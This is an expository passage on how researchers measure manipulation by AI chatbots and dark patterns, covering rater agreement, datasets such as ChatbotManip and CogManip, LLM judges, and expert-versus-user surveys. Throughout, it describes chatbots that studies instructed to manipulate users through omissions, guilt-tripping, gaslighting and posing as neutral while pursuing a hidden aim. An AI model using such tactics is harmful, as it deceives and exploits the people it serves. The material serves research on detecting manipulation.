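Both groups trusted AI assistants less at the end than at the start. This drop shouldn't be attributed to the labels, because the researchers took the final measurement after telling everyone that the chatbot had manipulated them on purpose, which is a good reason to become warier with or without DISARM. The labels may have lowered trust further on one of the four questions, since belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell more in the DISARM group.

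Participants in the LLMimic study also lost trust in AI during the first part of the experiment, before any chatbot tried to persuade them. On a seven-point scale, trust fell from 5.13 to 4.70 among those who played the game and from 4.91 to 4.54 among those who watched the video. The two groups did not differ reliably. Fan and colleagues suggest that trust fell in both because both lessons discussed what AI does badly.

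### Better judgement or more suspicion

DISARM could have protected people by teaching them which parts of the advice to discount, or by making them distrust everything the chatbot told them. Either would have produced the same small belief shift, because every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative. The labels also came from the chatbot itself, which had to plan its tactic before writing each reply, so participants never saw warnings on an honest chatbot's advice.

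The ratings may reflect some general suspicion. People with DISARM rated the chatbot lower on all ten measures, including capability, although capability fell less than ethics or reliability. They also rated its advice lower than the other group did after both groups had learned the hidden goal, so a difference in knowledge of the manipulation can't explain the remaining gap. But the DISARM group had also read detailed criticisms of individual replies, which gave them specific reasons to think less of the advice.

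Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing an honest chatbot alongside the manipulative one and labelling some conversations with each. Good labels should reduce the manipulative chatbot's influence and leave sound advice as persuasive as before. Sagarin's first experiment used the same logic with advertisements, and his students became more resistant to manipulative advertisements but not to honest ones. LLMimic's charity and hotel chatbots offer a rougher comparison, in which participants also became more resistant to requests that the researchers considered ethical.

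In real use, wrong labels could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a warning system checks 1,000 replies from shopping chatbots, of which 50 are manipulative. It catches 40 of these and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 honest replies, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. About 70 percent of its 135 warnings are therefore wrong. If a mistaken warning appears beside an honest reply that tells our shopper about her two-year guarantee, she may dismiss the reply and buy the warranty after all. Users may also find the ten unflagged manipulative replies more credible, because they take the missing label as a sign that the advice is safe.

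*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* relied on the chatbot's own plans because labelling from the text had failed. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies independently and agreed only moderately, and a language model given the same task hardly agreed with them. An outside system would not normally have access to a shop chatbot's instructions or plans. Highlighting suspicious words would also do little about omissions. In the warranty chatbot's reply, a label could mark the compliment and the flooded kitchen, but not the guarantee that the reply left out.

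## How manipulation in AI outputs is rated

The two DISARM researchers who labelled 100 replies by hand agreed with each other only moderately, and other teams have had similar trouble agreeing. Most claims about how often chatbots manipulate people depend on ratings like these, so it matters how researchers collect them.

Suppose a consumer group obtains 100 conversations with the warranty chatbot and wants to report how many are manipulative. It has to choose a definition and turn it into a codebook, which tells raters what to count and how to handle borderline cases. It then recruits and trains raters, who rate the conversations independently. Afterwards, it calculates how much they agree and settles disagreements, usually by discussion or majority vote. If it later wants to check a million conversations, it will probably give the codebook to an LLM judge and test the judge against the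 human ratings. Two groups could follow all these steps carefully with the same 100 conversations and report very different percentages.

### Writing the codebook

For *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama models write conversations between a chatbot and a user. They told the models to make the chatbot use one of seven manipulative tactics, be persuasive, or simply be helpful. The tactics come from a list by Noggle and include guilt-tripping, peer pressure and negging (undermining someone's confidence with backhanded remarks). They chose this list partly because ordinary raters understand "peer pressure" more easily than terms like "rationalisation", which another taxonomy uses. But none of the seven tactics covers leaving something out. A rater could record the flooded kitchen as fear enhancement, but could count the missing guarantee only when answering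 a general question about whether the chatbot was manipulative.

The codebook in *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has 15 strategies, several of which are forms of concealment. One is "strategic sandbagging", in which a chatbot with a definite aim poses as neutral. The same words from the warranty chatbot would probably score higher on this codebook than on the first.

Clear rules help raters agree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this by coding political texts themselves. On one task, about an adversary's domestic politics, their agreement was about 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then wrote clearer definitions, listed what to include and exclude, added guidance for mixed cases, and coded the same texts again. Agreement rose to 0.64, perhaps partly because they had seen the texts before and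 had written the new rules. But several language models, which had neither advantage, also agreed much better with the humans under the new rules.

Raters can also agree closely without measuring manipulation. For example, they would agree almost perfectly if the consumer group told them to count every reply that contains the word "only". Nakamura and colleagues describe this as a tension between reliability and validity, and think that any codebook worth using will leave some cases undecided.

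### What raters see and how they answer

With a yes-or-no question, each rater sets their own threshold. A graded scale lets them express doubt, but whoever reports a percentage must still choose a cut-off. If three raters give the warranty reply 3, 4 and 5 out of 7, two of them are counted as rating it manipulative with a cut-off of 4, but only one is with a cut-off of 5.

Contro and colleagues had annotators rate conversations on seven-point scales. The annotators identified manipulation in about 84 percent of the conversations meant to be manipulative, 75 percent of those meant only to be persuasive, and 10 percent of the helpful ones. A stricter cut-off on the scale would lower all three figures. Treating the 84 percent as a recognition rate and the 10 percent as a false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 2.3, compared with about 0.7 for users who judged social media screenshots. The high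 value isn't surprising, since the models wrote these conversations to display a particular tactic.

People also use graded scales differently. Yue and colleagues had raters score each of the 15 strategies from 0 to 10, so a conversation could total up to 150. Some raters' totals ranged from 0 to 120, and even raters who scored the same conversations used the scale differently. The researchers therefore standardised each person's scores by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. A lenient rater who gives three conversations 5, 10 and 15 and a severe one who gives them 60, 70 and 80 then have identical scores of −1, 0 and 1. The standardised scores preserve each rater's ranking but no longer show whether any of the three conversations was seriously manipulative.

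Ratings also depend on how much of a conversation raters read. A single reply may look harmless when the manipulation builds up over several. In *CogManip*, where each conversation has four turns, attempts to make the user dependent on the chatbot appeared mainly towards the end, so a rater who saw only the opening would have missed most of them. But raters also have more chances to find something in a long conversation. If each of a chatbot's replies had a 10 percent chance of being flagged, independently of the others, raters would flag at least one reply in 65 percent of its ten-reply conversations.

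Raters may or may not know the chatbot's hidden aim. Yue and colleagues gave each tested model a secret target and a description of the user's weaknesses, and asked it to write down its reasoning before every reply. The simulated user saw only the reply, while the judges assessed the reasoning as well. A sympathetic remark counts as manipulation under these rules if the model planned it as a tactic, even if someone who read only the conversation would have no reason to object to it. Such ratings come closer to measuring intent, in the loose sense of a stated plan, than perceived manipulation.

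### Correcting for chance

Two raters will agree on some replies even if they answer at random. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two raters, subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters read the consumer group's 100 conversations and agree on 70 percent of them, marking 30 as manipulative and 40 as not manipulative. Of the 30 they disagree on, each rater marks a different 15 as manipulative.

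Each rater called 45 conversations manipulative and 55 not. If they had assigned these labels at random, both would say "manipulative" in 0.45 × 0.45, or 20.25 percent, of cases and "not manipulative" in 0.55 × 0.55, or 30.25 percent. Chance agreement is the sum, 50.5 percent. The raters agreed in 70 percent of cases, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39, meaning they achieved about two-fifths of the possible agreement beyond chance.

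Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha also allows more than two raters and can handle graded scales and missing ratings. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. By a common convention, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 counts as moderate agreement.

These coefficients give odd results when nearly everything falls into one category. Suppose the two raters both call 88 of the 100 conversations manipulative and 2 harmless, and disagree on the remaining 10, with each rater calling five of them manipulative. They now agree on 90 percent of conversations, but kappa falls to 0.23 because chance agreement is 87 percent. An alternative called Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, at 13 percent, and comes to 0.89. Both values are reasonable, because the raters agree about most conversations but agree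 on only two of the 12 that at least one of them considered harmless.

### The main datasets

Few of the collections of rated conversations that researchers have built contain real people talking to a chatbot. MentalManip, the oldest in the table below, consists of film dialogue. Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, thought films relied too much on stock situations, so they built MultiManip from the reality show *Survivor*, whose contestants have an incentive to manipulate each other. Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, asked a small language model the same questions with and without an instruction to manipulate, and had people rank the answers.

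| Dataset | Material | Human raters | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip | Film dialogue | Human annotators | Techniques used and vulnerabilities exploited | Moderate |
| MultiManip | 220 group conversations from *Survivor* | Five trained students | Yes or no, then which of 11 techniques | Fleiss' kappa 0.429 |
| ChatbotManip | 553 chatbot conversations written by LLMs | Seven people who passed a screening test | Seven tactics and manipulation in general, each from 1 to 7 | Alpha 0.61, AC1 0.80 (manipulation in general) |
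| CogManip | 13,000 conversations between two LLMs | 14 trained graduates, two for each of 1,680 conversations | 15 strategies, each from 0 to 10 | Correlation between humans and LLM judge 0.46 |
| Eshuijs and colleagues' answers | 520 questions, 130 of them rated by people | Three per question | Rank three answers by manipulativeness | Alpha 0.23 |

The figures in the last column can't be ranked against each other because the coefficients measure different things, the share of manipulative material varies, and some tasks are harder than others. The figure for CogManip doesn't describe agreement among people.

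The studies also selected and trained their raters differently, which may have affected how much they agreed. To work on ChatbotManip, raters had to match every tactic to its definition without a mistake, which ensured that they shared the researchers' concept of manipulation. Khanna and colleagues preferred students with experience in psychology or linguistics, trained them with examples and gave them a reference manual. Untrained members of the public would probably agree less. But the *Survivor* raters had a harder task than people who read a chatbot's sales pitch, because they had to follow alliances and grudges among several contestants.

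Each of these collections was also either filtered before raters saw it or written to order. Khanna and colleagues used a Llama model to find *Survivor* conversations that might contain manipulation. MentalManip used a key-phrase search and an automatic classifier to select film dialogue. Raters never saw manipulation that was too subtle for these filters to catch, so they may have agreed with each other more than they would on everyday conversations.

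### Which tactics raters dispute

Contro and colleagues measured agreement on each tactic with 100 conversations that three annotators had read.

| Tactic | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Peer pressure | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Fear enhancement | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Gaslighting | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Reciprocity pressure | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.23 | 0.36 |
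| Negging | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Manipulation in general | 0.61 | 0.80 |

Raters agreed more on whether a conversation was manipulative than on which tactics it used. Agreement on peer pressure was close to agreement on manipulation in general, while agreement on guilt-tripping was low by both alpha and AC1. For the other tactics, the level of agreement depends on the measure. Agreement on emotional blackmail, for example, was low by alpha but fairly high by AC1, as one would expect if raters rarely saw it and so mostly agreed that it was absent.

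Gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own memory or judgement, has the lowest AC1 of all. This matters for one of the paper's main findings, that chatbots told only to be persuasive often gaslight users. Annotators reported gaslighting in 56 percent of such conversations. But if they disagreed about what it looks like, some of those conversations may contain only ordinary disagreement, such as a chatbot telling a user that their worries about a product are exaggerated.

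Yue and colleagues split gaslighting into separate strategies. In 13,000 conversations, their LLM judge found no case of a model denying facts or experiences that the user had described. It did often find softer strategies, such as redefining terms to play down a risk or blaming the user's sensitivity for an outside problem. The two teams used different models and scenarios, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that "gaslighting" is too broad a label to count reliably.

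The students who rated *Survivor* found anger, shaming and persuasion fairly easy to identify, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. Whether an accusation is manipulative depends on whether it's true, and a contestant who feigns innocence sounds much like one who is innocent, so the transcript may not be enough to judge either.

Eshuijs and colleagues began with 13 kinds of manipulation but dropped four from their main test because neither people nor an LLM judge could reliably tell the manipulative answers from the supposedly honest ones. One of the four was the false dichotomy, where a chatbot presents two options as if no others existed. The supposedly honest answers often did this too, so the researchers had good reason to drop the category. But judges appear better at detecting manipulation on the remaining nine kinds than they would on all 13.

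### Disagreement among experts

Specialists agree with each other more than students do on some tasks, but their agreement can still be limited. In *Circumvention by design* (Soe, Nordberg and colleagues, 2020), two researchers independently examined cookie consent notices on 300 news and magazine websites and recorded whether each of five types of dark pattern was present: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. Their inter-rater reliability was only 67 percent.

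If the 67 percent is simple agreement, as the percentage suggests, the figure corrected for chance is much lower. If each rater found a given dark pattern in half of the notices, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa, the corrected figure, would be 0.34. If each rater found it in 30 percent, chance agreement would be 58 percent and kappa would be about 0.21.

The researchers' written comments explain much of the disagreement. The five types overlap, so one researcher might call a hidden "decline" option obstruction while the other calls it interface interference, both with good arguments. Some researchers also paid more attention to layout and others to wording. Soe and colleagues point out that they may have noticed different problems in the same notice rather than disagreed in principle. The researchers had far less trouble deciding that something was wrong. In their first survey,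 they found at least one dark pattern in each of the 300 notices.

Expert disagreement also makes it hard to compare experts with machines, because experts usually supply the correct answers. One way around this is to create examples for which the correct answer is specified in advance. *UX experts vs. AI* (Nwokeji, Nkwo and colleagues, 2026, in *AI and Ethics*) compares how well user experience specialists and language models detect dark patterns, using 400 images of interfaces. GPT-4.1 generated 200 of these, in matched pairs with and without a dark pattern. The other 200 are screenshots of interfaces made by people. The experts judge the generated images, and the models judge the human-made ones.

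The matched pairs make it possible to measure false alarms. But a difference in scores between experts and models could come from the images, since generated dark patterns may be cruder or stranger than real ones. The labels also have different origins. A generated image is labeled a dark pattern because GPT-4.1 was asked for one, but as the false dichotomies above show, a model doesn't always produce the contrast it was asked for. For a direct comparison, both groups would need to judge the same images.

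### Majority votes and minority views

Most researchers reduce the ratings of each item to a single label. Khanna and colleagues used the majority vote of their five students, so a conversation that split them three to two got the same label as one they all agreed on. Majority voting makes sense if there is a right answer that raters sometimes miss, because careless errors tend to cancel out when several people vote.

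In Eshuijs and colleagues' ranking task, 77 percent of individual ratings on the nine categories they kept placed the manipulative answer above the honest one. Although the three raters agreed poorly on individual items, the figure rose to 92 percent in what appears to be a count by question, with their ratings combined.

Perspectivists hold that people can read the same text differently for good reasons, and that a dataset should preserve their separate answers rather than treat disagreement as error. In the invented example at the start, 45 percent of lay readers called the plain, honest warranty reply manipulative. A majority vote would label it "not manipulative", the same label it would give a reply that nobody objected to. A company that relied on the label would not learn that almost half its customers distrusted the disclosure. A majority vote can also hide who disagrees. *To Err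 Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) cites research in which labels for toxic language varied with the raters' racial identity. When groups differ like this, the majority label mostly reflects which group had more raters.

Some disagreement between raters comes from carelessness and isn't worth preserving. Nakamura and colleagues offer a way to distinguish it from disagreement caused by ambiguous texts. Careless mistakes should be scattered roughly at random, while an ambiguous text should divide many different raters. In seven political science tasks on which people agreed fairly well, language models matched a human coder about 89 percent of the time on texts where the other two humans agreed, and 66 percent where those two were split. Crowd workers also disagreed more about the texts that divided the three coders. This is good evidence that some texts are ambiguous,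 but it can't show whether different kinds of people read them differently. That would require comparing the answers of, say, older and younger raters, or people who have and haven't been misled by a chatbot.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish prescriptive codebooks, in which all raters apply one concept, from descriptive ones, in which raters give their own view. Disagreement between raters means that the rules of a prescriptive codebook need revision, whereas in descriptive rating it is part of the result. An inspector enforcing a ban on manipulative design needs a prescriptive codebook, but a researcher studying what ordinary people find manipulative needs a descriptive one. Screening out raters who define the word differently would defeat the researcher's purpose.

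Nakamura and colleagues also suggest avoiding forced labels by calculating the total twice, once with all ambiguous cases counted as "no" and once with all counted as "yes". If the consumer group treats the 30 conversations that split its raters as ambiguous, it can report that between 30 and 60 percent of the conversations were manipulative. A single figure of 45 percent would look more precise but hide how heavily the answer depends on borderline cases.

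### Handing the codebook to a language model

Human raters are slow, and most large studies now use an LLM judge for most of the rating. The evidence for using LLMs this way is fairly encouraging on ordinary text classification. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 language models the same codebooks as human coders for tasks from 14 political science studies. In the seven tasks where the human coders agreed more, their agreement with each other averaged an alpha of 0.61, and all but the oldest model had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven tasks, the human coders agreed much less, both with each other and with the models. The study's 165 crowd workers agreed less with the human coders than the models did.

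Agreement among the three coders depended heavily on what they were rating. Their alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02, slightly worse than chance, for emotive rhetoric. Agreement about manipulation is probably closer to the level for emotive rhetoric. Better training might have helped, since the coders deliberately skipped practice rounds and discussion so that they would have no more information than the models.

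#### How the reference raters change the result

Researchers usually call a judge accurate if it reproduces human labels. Cheng and colleagues distinguish this from agreement with the truth, which nobody can observe directly. A judge's apparent accuracy therefore depends partly on how often the human raters are right. Suppose a judge gives the correct yes-or-no answer 90 percent of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the humans. It will match them in 86 percent of cases if they are right 95 percent of the time (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05), but in only 70 percent if they are right 75 percent of the time.

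The judge and the raters can also agree and both be wrong, for example if they both mistake flattery for politeness. A judge trained on people's preferences might well share their bias toward praise.

Across nine tasks from management research, Cheng and colleagues found that experts agreed with each other more than crowd workers did, by 0.1 to 0.4 points. In the six tasks where the researchers wrote their own instructions, repeatedly revising those instructions raised the kappa between language models and human labels by 0.1 to 0.5. A language model's poor score may therefore reflect hasty instructions or unreliable human raters rather than poor judgment by the model. But experts who agree with each other can still be wrong, because they may have learned to overlook the same things.

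Instructions can steer even a good general-purpose judge. Yue and colleagues told their judge that subtle actions count as manipulation, that it should find as many strategies as possible, and that it should not give a score of 0 lightly. These instructions make false alarms more likely, because a judge that looks for hidden aims may find them even in a neutral answer. When the researchers told one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and creating dependency fell, but its score for strategic sandbagging rose. They accept that such increases may reflect cautious wording rather than clearly harmful manipulation.

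After standardisation, this judge's total scores correlated with the human ones at 0.459, which the researchers consider strong evidence that the judge is reliable. A correlation of that size in 1,680 conversations could hardly be due to chance, but the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human scores. How good that is depends on how closely people agree with each other. The judge would be almost as good as another person if two people's ratings of the same conversations correlated at 0.5, but much worse if they correlated at 0.8.

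The judge also scored how well the user resisted the chatbot. When averaged for each model and type of scenario, these scores had a correlation of about −0.89 with the judge's manipulation scores. This is weak evidence about real people, because GPT-4o played the user, with an instruction that gave it a 30 to 60 percent chance of wavering when the chatbot touched on a weakness, and the same judge gave both sets of scores.

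High agreement can also be partly due to chance. The LLM judge in Eshuijs and colleagues' study matched the majority of human raters on 84 percent of the questions that had a clear winner. Both nearly always picked the answer that the researchers had designed to be manipulative, so they would have agreed on 77 percent by chance. Corrected for chance, as in kappa, the agreement is about 0.30.

Eshuijs and colleagues found that a judge often did better when it could compare two versions of an answer. They adjusted the tested model's internal activity to make it more honest, had it answer the question again, and showed the judge both answers. They measured how often the judge scored a manipulative answer higher than an honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the second version raised GPT-4.1's average across the nine categories from 0.893 to 0.946, but the smallest model in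 the same family got worse. GPT-4.1 also got worse at detecting flattering comments on poems, which it had already caught almost every time. People who saw chatbot answers in pairs also seemed to benefit from the comparison, so a judge tested on pairs may do worse when assessing one conversation at a time.

Lay ratings of manipulation measure how the public perceives a reply, and should not be treated as a cheap, noisy substitute for expert ratings. In the invented warranty example, 80 percent of experts and 35 percent of lay readers called the friendly reply manipulative. A judge that flags the reply would agree with most experts but not with most lay readers, and training the raters further would not settle which result to report. Experts are the better reference for finding breaches of an agreed standard. If the aim is to learn how the public sees the reply, the judge should be tested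 against lay ratings, and a judge that predicted the 35 percent would be more useful than one that always gave the majority's answer.

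## Whether experts can predict how users see manipulative designs

Human experts, as well as language models, might be able to predict how the public will see a screen or a reply. Courts, regulators and companies already consult human experts, and may want to know what an ordinary customer would notice. A survey of customers can show whether an expert's forecast is right.

In *How Well Do Experts Understand End-Users' Perceptions of Manipulative Patterns?*, Keleher, Westin and colleagues (2022) used a survey to compare how experts expected users to perceive manipulative designs with what users reported. They knew of no earlier study that had made this comparison directly.

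### How the survey worked

In the summer of 2021, Keleher and colleagues collected usable answers from 115 users in Canada and from 27 experts. They recruited the users through Prolific, an online survey platform. They recruited the experts by emailing people who had published on manipulative design and by posting in online groups about it. Only 15 percent of the users had heard of dark patterns, although about 38 percent had some technical education.

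Each participant saw six screenshots from a set of 18, with a short description of the situation, such as shopping online. Users imagined themselves in the situation and gave their own reactions, while experts imagined a user in it and predicted how users would answer. Participants rated each screenshot on ten six-point scales between opposite adjectives. Three scales concern the honesty and fairness of the design: honest or deceitful, ethical or unethical, and respectful of privacy or intrusive. The other seven are more general, such as helpful or useless, organised or cluttered, and enjoyable or annoying.

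Adding up the ten answers gives a score from 10 to 60, and higher scores are more negative. The midpoint is 35.

Participants gave these ratings before reading a definition of dark patterns as tricks that make people do things they didn't mean to and that earn companies money at users' expense. They then looked at the same six screenshots again and said whether each one was a dark pattern. This time the experts gave their own answers, so the survey includes their predictions of users' adjective ratings but not of users' yes-or-no answers.

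Keleher and colleagues dropped two screenshots during the analysis because they were not clear examples of their type. Of the remaining 16, seven showed explicit dark patterns from the research literature and four showed subtler, implicit ones. The other five used milder influence that the literature had not established as a dark pattern, such as playing the next episode automatically. The researchers call this sorting subjective and say it has no absolutely correct answer.

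### The yes-or-no verdicts

Users labeled about half of the explicit and implicit examples as dark patterns, even though they had just been given the definition. Experts did so more often, but the two groups' judgments differed significantly on only two of the 16 screenshots, a low-stock warning (p = 0.042) and a page that left it unclear whether "Continue" or "Cancel" would end a membership (p = 0.021).

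These results are weak evidence that experts and users agree, because only seven to nine experts saw each screenshot. If 18 of 37 users (49 percent) and six of seven experts (86 percent) called a screen a dark pattern, the test that Keleher and colleagues used would give a p-value of about 0.11, which is not significant. The two significant differences are also weak evidence of disagreement, since one or two of 16 tests could easily give p-values below 0.05 by chance.

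Most users did not regard the low-stock warning as a dark pattern. Keleher and colleagues suggest that many believed it. But a screenshot can't show whether a product is really running out, and an honest shop might display the same words. Some users may have noticed the pressure and accepted it, as Japanese shoppers often did.

One screenshot showed two similar products priced in different units, which makes them hard to compare. The literature lists this as an explicit dark pattern, but more than half of the experts who saw it said it was not one.

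### The forecasts

Experts expected users to react more negatively than they did on 14 of the 16 screenshots.

| Screenshot | Group | Users' median | Experts' median forecast | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer that appears in place of a ticket confirmation | Explicit | 26 | 33 | +7 | 0.014 |
| Low-stock warning | Explicit | 23 | 26 | +3 | 0.28 |
| Similar products priced in different units | Explicit | 21 | 30 | +9 | 0.007 |
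| Advert that imitates a download button | Explicit | 29 | 36 | +7 | 0.004 |
| Article that requires an email address | Explicit | 25 | 30 | +5 | 0.016 |
| Refusal link that shames the user | Explicit | 17 | 26 | +9 | 0.0005 |
| Pop-up that users can't switch off for good | Explicit | 24 | 28 | +4 | 0.019 |
| Countdown to the end of a deal | Implicit | 27 | 30 | +3 | 0.097 |
| Donation request that is vague about the money's use | Implicit | 24 | 31 | +7 | 0.0008 |
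| Paid plan selected in advance | Implicit | 20 | 29 | +9 | 0.0003 |
| Cancellation page with confusing buttons | Implicit | 16 | 35 | +19 | 0.000009 |
| Related products | Mild | 18 | 21 | +3 | 0.007 |
| Unprompted notification | Mild | 22 | 22 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Next episode plays automatically | Mild | 14 | 24 | +10 | 0.0004 |
| Progress display for completing a profile | Mild | 17 | 20 | +3 | 0.081 |
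| Wording chosen to sound appealing | Mild | 22 | 20 | −2 | 1.00 |

Eleven of these differences are significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests to guard against chance findings, lowers it to about 0.3 percent. Five differences remain significant at that level: those for the shaming link, the donation request, the preselected plan, the cancellation page and the automatic next episode.

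The general tendency is better supported than most of the individual results. If experts were equally likely to guess too high or too low, they would err in the same direction on at least 14 of 15 screenshots (leaving out the tie) only about one time in 1,000. That figure treats the screenshots as independent, which overstates the evidence a little because the same 27 people made all the forecasts.

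Based on the published test statistics, a randomly chosen expert's forecast for the cancellation page would be more negative than a randomly chosen user's rating about 93 percent of the time. For the low-stock warning, the figure is about 63 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if the groups did not differ.

Experts' forecasts varied less than users' ratings on every screenshot except the one showing autoplay of the next episode. Some of this difference is expected, because each expert described a typical user while users described their own reactions. But the experts largely agreed on forecasts that were too negative, so asking a second expert would often not have exposed the mistake.

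### Getting the order right and the level wrong

A forecast can be wrong about how manipulative users find a set of designs overall, or about which ones they find more manipulative. Suppose 20, 35 and 50 percent of readers call three replies from the warranty chatbot manipulative. One expert predicts 50, 65 and 80 percent, which puts the replies in the right order but is 30 points too high for each. Another expert predicts 35 percent for all three, which matches the average but doesn't show which reply the most readers will call manipulative.

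Psychologists use *calibration* to mean accuracy about the overall level and *resolution* to mean accuracy about differences between items. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* reports four experiments on both. Participants studied trivia questions and estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer.

Keleher and colleagues did not separate the two, but their published medians make it possible to do so. All the averages, correlations and error sizes below are calculated from those medians and do not appear in the paper.

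The experts' median forecasts average 27.6 and the users' medians 21.6, so the experts overshot by 6.0 points on average. Their forecasts were still somewhat informative about how users would rank the screenshots. Excluding ties, the experts correctly predicted which of two screenshots users would dislike more in 80 of 112 pairs, or 71 percent, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. The correlation between the two sets of medians is about 0.48.

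One screenshot, the confusing cancellation page, lowers that correlation considerably. Users gave it a median of 16, the second most favourable of all, while experts forecast 35, the second least favourable. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.70. There is no good reason to exclude the page, since a large error on one of 16 designs is still a forecasting failure. But the two correlations suggest that experts rank most designs reasonably well and can be badly wrong about a particular one.

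Sixteen screenshots are too few to measure the correlation precisely. The estimate is 0.48, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below 0 to 0.79. Each screenshot had seven to nine experts, so replacing one or two of them could move a median by several points. Such noise tends to make a correlation look weaker than it is.

#### Why subtracting six points is not enough

If experts always overshot by the same amount, anyone who used their forecasts could simply subtract it. The overshoot was much larger for some kinds of design than for others, however:

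| Group | Users' average | Forecast average | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 explicit dark patterns | 23.6 | 29.9 | 6.3 |
| 4 implicit dark patterns | 21.8 | 31.3 | 9.5 |
| 5 mild designs | 18.6 | 21.4 | 2.8 |

Experts correctly predicted that users would rate the 11 explicit and implicit dark patterns more negatively than the mild designs, but they expected a gap of about 9 points when the actual gap was about 4.

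The experts' forecasts missed the users' medians by 6.3 points on average. Subtracting 6 points from every forecast reduces the average miss to 3.6 points, about the same as the 3.5 points from guessing the users' overall average of 21.6 for every screenshot. Without the cancellation page, the corrected forecasts do slightly better, missing by 2.9 points compared with 3.3 for the constant guess. Experts could not have used either method beforehand, because both need an average that only a survey of users can supply. The results do suggest that a small pilot survey would be more useful than expert forecasts to someone who needs to know the overall level of users' responses.

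The paper also found that users were more positive about implicit dark patterns than about explicit ones. In the group medians, this difference depends entirely on the cancellation page. The other three implicit designs average 23.7, almost the same as the explicit ones. Keleher and colleagues advise regulators to pay special attention to subtle manipulation because users are likely to overlook it. The advice is sensible, but the UK and Japanese studies support it better than these ratings do.

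### Whether experts overestimated recognition

Keleher and colleagues conclude that experts overestimate users' ability to recognise when an interface is manipulating them. This conclusion goes further than the experts' forecasts, which were about the adjectives users would apply to an interface. A user can find a page annoying and cluttered without suspecting manipulation, or recognise a sales trick and think it harmless.

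The total score is a poor measure of recognition because seven of its ten scales measure other things. A user who finds a page well made and easy to use might answer 2 on each of those seven but 5 on deceitful, unethical and intrusive. Her total would be 29, comfortably on the favourable side of the midpoint, even though she has noticed what is wrong with the page. That is as high as the users' most negative median, which was for the imitation download button.

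The paper also exaggerates how negative the forecasts were. It states in its conclusion that experts wrongly expected negative descriptions of nearly every image, but 14 of the 16 median forecasts are below the midpoint of 35, one is exactly 35, and only the forecast for the imitation download button, at 36, is above it. Experts mostly expected users' impressions to be mildly favourable, and they were more favourable than that.

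The honesty ratings more directly measure whether users recognise manipulation, and they do support the paper's conclusion. Experts generally expected users to find the explicit and implicit designs deceitful. For the download button, the donation request and the cancellation page, every expert predicted that users would lean towards "deceitful". Users leaned towards "honest", and only about half of them found even the most distrusted designs deceitful. The ethics ratings followed a similar pattern. Most users considered the cancellation page ethical, while all the experts had predicted the opposite.

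Experts and users were much closer on privacy, largely because users themselves found many of the dark patterns intrusive. So experts overestimated some kinds of criticism more than others. Users were more likely to notice that a site wanted their email address than that a button might not do what it appeared to do.

Experts overshot by 7.5 points on the dark patterns and 2.8 on the mild designs, which is further evidence for the paper's conclusion. We would expect this gap if experts assumed users would see what they saw themselves. If they had only thought users were more negative in general than they are, they should have overshot by about the same amount on both.

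This explanation does not fit two of the screenshots well. Experts' predictions were 9 points too high for the products priced in different units, although most experts did not consider that design a dark pattern themselves. Their predictions were 10 points too high for the automatic next episode, which both groups mostly regarded as harmless. Perhaps some experts assumed that anything they found irritating would irritate everyone, whether or not it was a trick.

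Experts probably overestimated how many users would recognize these designs as manipulative, but the survey can't establish by how much. Researchers could have measured this by also asking the experts, "What percentage of users will call this a dark pattern?" and comparing their answers with the labels they already had from lay people.

### The curse of knowledge

Keleher and colleagues attribute the experts' errors to what they already know. People who have read, or written, the literature on a trick find it difficult to imagine seeing the trick for the first time. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, describe the general problem with a simple model:

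forecast = w × (what the informed person believes) + (1 − w) × (what the less informed person believes)

The weight w measures how strongly people's own knowledge distorts their forecast. It is 0 if they set their extra knowledge aside completely and 1 if they act as though everybody shared it. For example, if a group of students expects a company to earn $4.00 a share, and somebody who knows that it earned $5.00 guesses that the students said $4.60, his w is 0.6.

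Camerer and colleagues tested the model with a similar task. They gave 51 business students financial reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings. A second group later saw the same reports with the actual earnings included, and guessed the first group's average prediction. This group earned money for guesses within 10 percent of that average, so they had good reason to ignore the actual earnings.

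One of the reports shows how the bias can arise. Diamond Shamrock earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. According to a remark in the report, an acquisition had reduced the 1979 earnings by about 30 cents, and the effect should be smaller the following year. Someone who knows earnings rose 29 cents may assume that any careful reader would have added the 30 cents back. But the remark seems important only because it explains a rise that the first group did not know about.

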